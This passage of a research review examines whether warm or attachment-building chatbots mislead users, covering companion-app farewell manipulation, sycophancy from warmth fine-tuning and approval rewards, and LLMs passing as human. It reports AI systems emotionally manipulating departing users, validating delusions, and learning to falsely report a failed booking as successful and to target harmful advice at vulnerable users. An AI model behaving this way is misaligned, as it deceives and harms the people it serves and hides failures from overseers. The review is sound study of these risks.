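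These numbers are less alarming than they sound because the main classification depended only on the direction of each trend. Someone who enjoyed the conversations slightly less and felt slightly sadder about their ending would count. Some of the sadness in the last week may also have come from losing a pleasant paid routine. That would not explain the difference between the models, but it makes the overall rise hard to interpret.

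The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish at once. 44% said goodbye, although it took time and earned no extra money. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people in another study who had talked to the model only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. But on average, people with relationship-seeking models said goodbye no more often than people with relationship-avoiding ones, so many of the goodbyes may have been ordinary politeness.

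A month of conversations with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. They felt slightly better right after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. This matters to the argument about manipulation because it removes one innocent explanation for participants' attachment, that the model was doing them good.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues measured attachment, not deception. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the model and talked about donating part of a £5 bonus. Those results could show whether attachment makes people easier to influence, but Kirk and colleagues left them for a separate paper. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) examines whether anthropomorphism explains the social effects of companion chatbots, which is also a different question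 from whether users believe falsehoods.

### Coming to believe that AI systems can feel

In Kirk and colleagues' study, people who had used a relationship-seeking model rated AI systems as seeming more conscious after four weeks, by 11.01 points out of 100. They also became more inclined, by 4.93 points, to think that AI systems really are conscious, know that they exist or have feelings, though most participants still did not believe this. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief a month later, so the change seems to require repeated contact.

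The trial's closest measure of deception was the change in users' beliefs about whether AI systems can feel. After using a model that expressed emotions and claimed experiences it had never had, users became more inclined to think that AI systems in general can feel. Whether this is an error is debatable, because people disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious. The model's claims of personal experience were clearly false, but the researchers did not report whether users believed them.

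It is unclear how believing that a chatbot is conscious would affect users' judgment of its other claims. Someone might think that a chatbot has feelings and still doubt what it says about pensions, as people do with friends. But a plea such as "please don't delete me" has more force for someone who thinks the chatbot can suffer. If belief in AI consciousness makes people easier to influence, it may do so more by making them respond to appeals to sympathy than by making them trust the chatbot's factual claims.

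### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Companion apps have a commercial reason to make such appeals, because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user tries to leave. They ran 200 conversations in each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing a user who exchanged a few messages with a character and then said goodbye.

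The researchers classified 37.4% of the replies from five of the six apps as emotionally manipulative. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some claimed to need the user. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which aims to improve well-being, produced none.

De Freitas and colleagues treat these replies as tactics that the companies use to keep people in the app, but the audit does not show why the characters wrote them. The replies could have other causes, since users create many of Character.ai's characters and an LLM could learn to write clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction. Whatever the cause, the replies count as manipulation because they play on users' emotions.

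The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot based on GPT-4, and then send it a farewell. Jessie answered with a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
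|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Protests at not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies delayed people, but the results do not support fear of loss or guilt as the cause. The most direct appeal to guilt had the smallest effect. The most effective reply told people there was one more thing, which gave them an obvious reason to write back and ask what it was. In questionnaires, people's extra messages were linked to curiosity and anger but not to guilt or enjoyment.

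People also complied less than their extra messages suggest. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 42.8% of participants answered politely, as they might with a person who was hard to get away from. Others were less gentle. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

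In another experiment, with 1,160 people, a chatbot's promise of one more thing as users said goodbye worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A chatbot can therefore influence people as they leave without first building a bond. The experiment did not test goodbyes to a companion someone has had for six months, and De Freitas and colleagues accept that guilt may matter more then.

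Staying for another 80 seconds is a minor harm, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone believed that Jessie needed them. People in the experiments did act against an intention they had just announced, although the researchers had told them to announce it. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and said how they would react. They rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but it did not make them more inclined to quit the app or criticize it publicly. Companies may therefore risk little by using this tactic, which keeps people talking longest.

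### Heavy users of ChatGPT

People can form a bond with a chatbot without using a companion app. In a survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of those had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

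Most users talked to ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. A survey of 4,076 users included some of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. These heavy users were slightly more likely than other respondents to consider ChatGPT a friend and to say a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up survey, so they may not have been typical.

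A small average effect across all users can hide a problem in a small group. If 1% of users became strongly attached, a trial with 1,000 ordinary people would include about ten of them, too few to study separately.

In an early part of the analysis, most of the emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text conversations. This could mean that human-like features such as voice encourage emotional use, but people choose when to use voice, and those who want company may prefer to talk. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial that the two organizations ran to separate these explanations. Researchers assigned each of 981 people a version of ChatGPT to use for four weeks, with differences in voice and in what they talked about.

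Phang and colleagues reported that using voice was associated with better well-being among people who had used ChatGPT for similar amounts of time. However, in the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, such as greater emotional dependence. Heavy use may have made them dependent, or people who were already lonely or prone to dependence may have used the chatbot more.

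The trial suggests that a human-sounding voice alone does not produce dependence. This does not contradict Kirk and colleagues, who had about twice as many participants and changed the model's behavior more directly. Neither part of the project measured whether users accepted false claims.

### False beliefs in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting attachment with false beliefs. Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Claude rated the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them.

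About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) contained signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for such distortion.

In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users they were right to believe that government agencies were stalking them or that they were prophets. Some users then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Claude rarely made things up in these conversations. More often, users asked it to confirm a suspicion they already had, and it did so emphatically. This is deception only in the broad sense that does not require intent, and it differs from a chatbot talking someone into a new belief.

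Sharma and colleagues also rated each conversation for four "amplifying factors", including attachment to the chatbot and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or social isolation. Conversations with more attachment or vulnerability were generally more likely to have the potential for disempowerment and to show signs that some kind of disempowerment, not necessarily a false belief, had occurred. Attachment and treating the chatbot as an authority had the two strongest links with those signs.

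This is consistent with attachment making people easier to mislead, but there are other explanations. Someone who believes in a conspiracy may grow attached to the only conversation partner that agrees. Long conversations give both attachment and false beliefs more time to appear. The same model also rated both attachment and false beliefs from the same transcript, so an emotional tone could have raised both ratings. The model's ratings were within one level of human reviewers' ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is not a demanding test on a four-level scale.

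Users did not seem to object to being misled. In a separate set of conversations with thumbs up or down ratings from users, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got more approval than average. Users were less happy when they had sent a message Claude had written for them, for example to a former partner, and then regretted it. They could see the result of the message but had no comparable way to discover that a belief was false.

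The study shows that attachment does not require an invented character, because the great majority of attached users had bonded with Claude itself, most often as a substitute for a therapist. However, the study did not vary or measure how human-like Claude was. It also covered only conversations with Claude, and rates may be quite different for other chatbots.

### Who is more vulnerable

A group of users can be vulnerable to deception because its members use companion chatbots more, become attached more easily, or are more likely to believe falsehoods. People often assume that lonely, distressed and young users are the easiest to deceive, but most of the evidence concerns use and attachment rather than belief in falsehoods.

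Loneliness is plausibly linked to all three. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory predicts that people who need company will see more humanity in a machine. Phang and colleagues found that participants who began the trial lonelier had worse well-being at the end. But loneliness tends to persist with or without a chatbot, so this does not show that the chatbot harmed lonely people more. None of these studies tested whether lonely users accepted more false advice.

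The evidence is somewhat stronger for people in distress. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and signs of disempowerment were more common where vulnerability was greater. However, that result doesn't separate false beliefs from other kinds of disempowerment. Some distressed people also have symptoms, such as believing that others are persecuting them, that would make false beliefs likely in any conversation. Distressed users may also get worse information, because some models trained to be warm make more mistakes when a user sounds sad.

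Younger people are more likely to use AI for companionship. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, the odds of having done so fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 25-year-old had roughly 1.8 times the odds of a 55-year-old. Kirk and colleagues also cite a report that puts use among American teenagers as high as 70%. This research cannot show whether teenagers are easier to deceive than adults once they use a chatbot, because the experiments on attachment and farewells included only adults. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users describe terrible individual cases, but they cannot show how common such harm is or whether adults in the same situation would have fared better.

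Even without such data, there are reasons to protect children and people in crisis, since a mistake may harm them more. But other people may also be at risk. The researchers knew of no particular vulnerability in the adults who stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing".

### Whether the bond is really attachment

The MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy". In *Alone Together* (2011), which draws on her observations of children and older people with robotic toys and pets, she argued that people were starting to accept a performance of care in place of real care. On this view, the bond is misleading even when it feels pleasant, because the machine does not care about the user.

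Even if Turkle describes the machine correctly, its users may not be deceived. Most participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial still saw the model as more like a tool than a friend and doubted that AI systems were conscious. They could enjoy a sympathetic reply while knowing it was a performance, just as Natale says people do with many everyday illusions. Turkle could answer that people respond emotionally to a performance whatever they believe about it, and the growth in separation distress partly supports her.

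Sceptics can also question whether "attachment" is the right word. John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory by studying young children and their mothers. In their theory, an attached person seeks to be near someone, turns to them for comfort, feels confident enough to explore when they are present and protests when they leave. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress with a single question about sadness, which people also feel when a television series ends. The average answer was below the middle of the scale.

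The case for addiction is even weaker. Addicted people typically keep using something despite serious harm to their health or livelihood, and Kirk and colleagues found no such harm on average. Stronger doses of a drug also tend to produce more dependence, but the most relationship-seeking model produced less attachment than the moderate one. Kirk and colleagues think it may be more accurate to say that chatbots can take time away from better activities. However, their sample represented the general population, so it could easily have missed the few people whose relationship with a chatbot resembles an addiction.

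Whether an emotional bond with an AI system changes which claims people accept matters more for deception than what the bond is called. Researchers could test whether it does by giving some people a relationship-seeking model and others a neutral one for a month, then having both models give the same mix of true and false advice.

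## How training for warmth changes what the system says

A friendly chatbot can mislead people without making them any more gullible. The number of falsehoods a user accepts depends on two things:

falsehoods accepted = false statements heard × share of them believed

The evidence so far has mostly concerned the second factor. Training a chatbot to be warm may also increase the first, by causing it to make more factual errors or agree with users' mistakes more often. Several models became less accurate after such training, though researchers disagree about whether warmth was the cause.

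### Five models trained to sound like a friend

The main evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound like a close, supportive friend, without changing any facts. They then fine-tuned five models (GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and two sizes of Meta's Llama) on the rewritten conversations. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's connection strengths so that it writes more like the examples it is given. People who compared the models' replies from before and after this training found the later ones warmer.

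The original and warm models then answered the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more errors on all four subjects, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. On average, training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points. For example, when asked whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small suggested exploring the history together and said that declassified documents supported his escape.

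Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. The average gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

When users suggested a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as evidence of greater sycophancy. However, the warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher when users suggested nothing, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect extra agreement with the user. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that sycophancy also varies with how certain the user claims to be, even in models not trained for warmth.

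### An average of 7 points and a headline of 30

The abstract reports that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher, which is hard to reconcile with an average increase of 7.43 points. The appendix to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), explains the difference by giving separate results for each model and type of message. The table shows how many points warmth training added to the error rate in three cases.

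| Model | Plain question | User sounds sad | User sounds sad and suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

The gap reached 10 points in only about a third of the 90 combinations of model and message in the appendix, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. For GPT-4o, the only one of the five models that many people were using through ChatGPT, the gap was never much more than 8 points. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse cases. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) led with the top of that range when they announced the study, saying that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate".

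Sadness widened the gap on average, but not in every model. The gap grew considerably in Qwen-32B and both Llama models but shrank in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A company with a warm chatbot has good reason to check whether it makes more mistakes with sad users, but can't assume that it does.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its new style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Warm replies were somewhat shorter, but accounting for length reduced the average gap only to 6.99 points.

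In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below, so something about the warm versions seems to have caused the increase in errors. Instructing the same three models to be warm, without fine-tuning, also tended to reduce accuracy, but by less and not as consistently.

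However, a cold style may itself affect accuracy. Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78% to 85% after cold training, so brevity and directness may have improved its answers enough to hide damage from training on the conversations. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a neutral comparison by fine-tuning models on the chatbot's original replies, with the tone unchanged. They used three models, two of them newer than any in the first study, and about ten times as many conversations from the same source. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests that both studies used.

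| Test | Tone of the training replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | Unchanged | −9 | −9 | −3 |
| | Warm | −9 | −6 | −2 |
| Trivia | Unchanged | −2 | −5 | −14 |
| | Warm | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| Medicine | Unchanged | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| | Warm | −3 | −4 | −9 |

Across the whole table, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on unchanged replies and 5.9 points after training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the short, factual test questions. On this view, training a model on one kind of task makes it worse at the other, whatever the tone of the replies.

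This seriously challenges the first study but does not refute it. Training on ten times as many conversations could itself do more damage and hide a smaller effect of warmth. Two of the new study's three tests were multiple-choice, which gives a warm model little opportunity to soften a correction. The comparison also leaves out sad users. Shi and colleagues tested sycophancy, but all three models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time, so they could hardly get worse.

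Some results suggest that warmth itself matters. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. A mismatch in training data can't explain this drop, because it came from an instruction. The same instruction raised Llama-3.1-8B's score in mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved its score in medical reasoning, so the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking steering vector also increased sycophancy without any fine-tuning. Warmth probably makes some models less truthful, but the effect of warmth alone may well be smaller than 7.43 points.

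### How approval rewards flattery

A chatbot can learn to flatter users even if nobody sets out to make it warm. After a model has learned to predict text, developers have it write many answers, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the score usually reflects what people like, so if people prefer agreement to correction, the training rewards agreement.

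Suppose a developer scores each answer as

score = *a* × approval + *w* × accuracy

where approval is the share of users who give a thumbs-up and accuracy is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Imagine users with a mistaken belief, 80% of whom approve when the chatbot agrees with them and 60% when it corrects them. With *a* = 1 and *w* = 0.3, agreement scores 0.8 and correction scores 0.9, so training favors the truth. If the developer doubles the weight on approval and leaves the rest alone, agreement scores 1.6 and correction only 1.5. The model now learns to agree, although accuracy counts for as much as it did before.

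Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had made several changes, including adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

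OpenAI's checks before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Asking users what they like is a poor way to detect flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered will rate it highly. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes, so the role of the thumbs-up signal is plausible but unproven.

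### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of training on approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small model that refuses most harmful requests, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other LLMs.

In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. This false claim is deception, at least in the broad sense that does not require intent. In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and it learned to encourage them because they rewarded encouragement.

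Not every user would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy scenario with only 2% of users doing so. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from character descriptions that implied they were gullible or dependent on it, and it gave them harmful advice while behaving normally with everyone else. This strategy earns the most approval because each group gets the answers it likes. The harm would barely show in an average across all users, and standard tests for sycophancy showed no change in this model.

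Adding examples of safe behavior to the training data did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking chatbot then switched from lying about the booking to discouraging people from traveling.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and designed them to reward harmful behavior. Their experiments therefore show what a model can learn if some people reward manipulation, but not how many people would. The approval ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude suggest that some real users do reward a model for misleading them.

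### What flattery does to users' judgment

People also trust a flattering chatbot more, according to experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did when answering similar questions. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit forum posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

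In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community's verdict. In a third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. In all three, sycophancy made people more convinced that they were right, by 1 to 2 points on a seven-point scale. It also made them less willing to apologize or make amends, by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

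One of the experiments varied the style of the replies as well as their content, with some participants reading warm, human-like replies and others neutral, machine-like ones. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another experiment, attributing the reply to a human or an AI system made no difference either. These results are some of the clearest evidence that a chatbot's agreement with its users can distort their judgment whether or not it seems human. If warmth misleads people in this setting, it probably does so by changing what the chatbot says.

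The experiments measured opinions and intentions, not whether anyone apologized. They also compared replies that supported people with replies that didn't, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, nobody had independently judged who was right, so some participants may have been in the right. The results therefore show that sycophancy affects how people judge their own conduct, which is similar to accepting a falsehood but not the same.

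Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and were more inclined to use them again. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality. Cheng and colleagues worry that companies therefore have little reason to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI's withdrawal of its update shows that the incentive to keep sycophancy has limits, at least when the flattery is obvious. Milder flattery that users find pleasant may last longer.

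### From false statements to false beliefs

The only human participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were people who rated the models' replies. The study shows that warm models made more false statements, but it did not test whether users would believe those statements.

Across the five models, the average error rate on plain questions rose from about 19% to 25%. The table gives a rough estimate of how many wrong answers a user would accept if she asked 1,000 such questions. The 50% and 67% are the illustrative chances of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral and the warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' quiz.

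| Case | Wrong answers | Share accepted | Falsehoods accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 187 | 50% | 93 |
| Warm model, user's judgment unchanged | 254 | 50% | 127 |
| Warm model, user also more willing to agree | 254 | 67% | 170 |

In the second row, the user accepts about a third more falsehoods although she is no easier to deceive. In the third row, the two effects multiply. This row is much less reliable, because Yazan and colleagues' result was uncertain and their flood experiment suggested the opposite effect.

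The calculation could be too high or too low. Users might notice that a warm chatbot makes more mistakes and become more careful, though that seems unlikely without feedback. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people needed feedback before they distrusted an adviser that was always wrong. The extra errors may also be unusually easy to spot, or may concern questions that few people ask. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that messages combining a factual question with sadness or a personal disclosure may be rare in practice.

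When a chatbot endorses a false belief that a user already holds, she may become surer of it or miss a correction that an accurate chatbot would have offered. How much harm this does depends on whether the correction would have worked, and tests of the models alone can't measure that.

In a study that did involve people, cited by Williams and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback could lead models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers to factual and programming questions. This supports the claim that a model's training can lead users to make mistakes, but the models were trained for approval, not warmth. To test the effect of warmth directly, researchers could have people ask questions of an original model and its warm version, then measure what they believed afterwards.

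### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training for warmth may reduce accuracy because models learn from human conversation, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, and from raters who reward warmth over correctness. They do not claim that every way of making a model warm must make it less accurate. Developers could try rewarding both qualities at once, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. The researchers leave open whether either would work.

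Shi and colleagues built a smaller set of 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests more closely. When they made every reply warm, accuracy on common misconceptions fell by 2 points in one model and not at all in the other two. This suggests that developers can avoid much of the loss by choosing better training data.

They also tried matching the tone to the task, with direct replies for mathematics, firm ones for questions that invite flattery, professional ones for medicine and warm ones for emotional support. This helped most on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. Making every reply warm reduced honesty on this test by 9 to 23 points, while matching the tone reduced it by 6 to 8 points in two models and raised it by 20 in the third. The test has only 125 questions, so the exact figures are unreliable, but matching the tone did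 better in all three models. It did not solve sycophancy, since the share of answers in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted agreeing with the user rose only from 3.7% to 9.6%.

Research on models' internal activity suggests that warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that steering a model away from sycophancy also made it much less warm. Steering it toward warmth at the same time did not fully restore the lost warmth, even after the researchers removed the part of the warmth vector that overlapped with sycophancy.

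Other results show that the link can be weak or absent. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 openly available models with agreeable and disagreeable personas. The agreeable personas made some models much more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on others. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training that involved a less agreeable persona made models less likely to comply with harmful requests and still left them warmer than before, though they lost a little general knowledge. This suggests that a model can become friendlier without becoming more compliant, but it doesn't show that the models became more truthful.

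## Fraud and systems that pass as human

In most of the experiments so far, participants knew or could easily guess that they were dealing with an AI system. But people usually assume that a friendly stranger who messages them is a person, and a fraudster can exploit that assumption. LLMs can now pass as human in short text conversations, and participants in one small experiment trusted them more than they trusted human partners. Mistaking an AI system for a person is a different error, though, from seeing human traits in something one knows is a machine.

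### Choosing between a person and a machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in a written conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run several versions of this test, including a two-party version in which a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. A suspicious judge will also mistake some real people for machines, so the fair comparison is with how often judges recognize real people as human, which may be far from 50%.

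An earlier two-party test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), found that people were better at spotting AI systems if they knew more about LLMs or had played more rounds. Asking the questions oneself may also help, since in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who only read transcripts of Turing test conversations judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the real humans.

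The three-party version, which is closer to Turing's original idea, avoids the problem with the benchmark. The judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time, knows that there is one of each, and must pick the person. A judge who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine half the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that judges picked each of three AI systems at least half the time when the systems were suitably instructed. Nearly 500 students and online participants took part, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, and the conversations lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a replication.

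When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a specific human character, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with 36% without a character. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B rose from 38% to 56% when given a character. Bergen says the models won by showing human fallibility and did not need to show off their knowledge.

Some judges may not have tried very hard, since 23% picked ELIZA over a real person. If judges who couldn't tell the two apart chose at random and everyone else was right, 46% of judges must have been guessing. Others may have picked ELIZA because it seemed too clumsy to be a modern AI system. Careless guessing could account for much of Llama's 56%, but it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because guessing pulls every score towards 50%.

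A human persona therefore matters far more when people don't know what they are talking to. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and human-like presentation made it seem only slightly more human. The Turing tests also suggest that an LLM is more likely to pass as human when someone has told it to, and a fraudster can give that instruction.

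These experiments measured whether judges mistook a machine for a person, not whether they would accept a claim or hand over money. The judges had only a few minutes and nothing to lose, which would tend to make them easier to deceive than fraud victims. But they were also looking for a machine and had a real person to compare it with, and victims usually have neither advantage.

### Software notices what people miss

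Researchers in Zurich, Amsterdam and the United States seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, they describe AI-generated wording as "systematically distinguishable from human communication", AFP reported. The same journal had published Jones and Bergen's paper in May.

For the preprint *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit by writing one-sentence replies to real posts. They trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. It was right at least 85% of the time when the models had only a description of the user. When the researchers tried to make the replies more convincing, for example by showing the models samples of the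 user's writing, the classifier was still right 70–80% of the time. Emotional tone remained one of the most reliable signs that a model had written a reply.

The two papers tested different systems on different tasks. In Pagan and colleagues' study, a model's single sentence about politics had to resemble what one particular user might write, whereas GPT-4.5 only had to seem human. Eight of the nine models in Pagan and colleagues' study were small. The larger one was no more convincing than the others, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gap in results, but the study did not include GPT-4.5 or anything comparable.

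Both results could hold even if people and the classifier judged the same texts. The classifier learned from thousands of replies labeled as human or machine, and it could pick up slight differences in word length or toxicity that readers would miss. People rely on rougher cues. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, found that readers associate contractions, first-person pronouns and family topics with human authors. These cues are unreliable, and a machine can use them to seem "more human than human".

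How well people recognize AI-written text without software depends on the text. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) describes a German study in which ten human judges correctly identified whether a person or a chatbot had written short self-descriptions about 83% of the time. They noticed that the chatbots' texts were longer and more stilted, and did worse when the researchers matched the lengths. By contrast, the 1,054 participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) could not reliably distinguish LLM-written news articles from human-written ones. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) found that two automated detectors reached 88% accuracy on the study's texts, clearly better than human readers.

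A classifier that correctly labels about 75% of single messages can become very accurate over a whole conversation. If its mistakes on different messages were independent, taking the majority label across nine messages would give the right answer about 95% of the time. Real mistakes are probably not independent, because a person with an unusual style will look like a machine in every message, but more text should still improve accuracy.

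Yet the same classifier would be nearly useless for warning someone that a particular message came from a machine. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 strangers who write to someone are machines, and the classifier correctly identifies 75% of the machines and 75% of the people. It would flag about 8 of the machines and 248 of the people, so only 3% of its warnings would be correct.

### A week of messages from a stranger

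In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. The researchers also tested whether an AI system could win as much trust as a human operator.

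The researchers told participants that the study was about how relationships form online and that each of them would text two people for seven days. One partner was a trained member of university staff, and the other was an AI system based on models that are now well out of date. The conversations were friendly, not romantic, and participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 dropped out for reasons such as lack of time, leaving 22.

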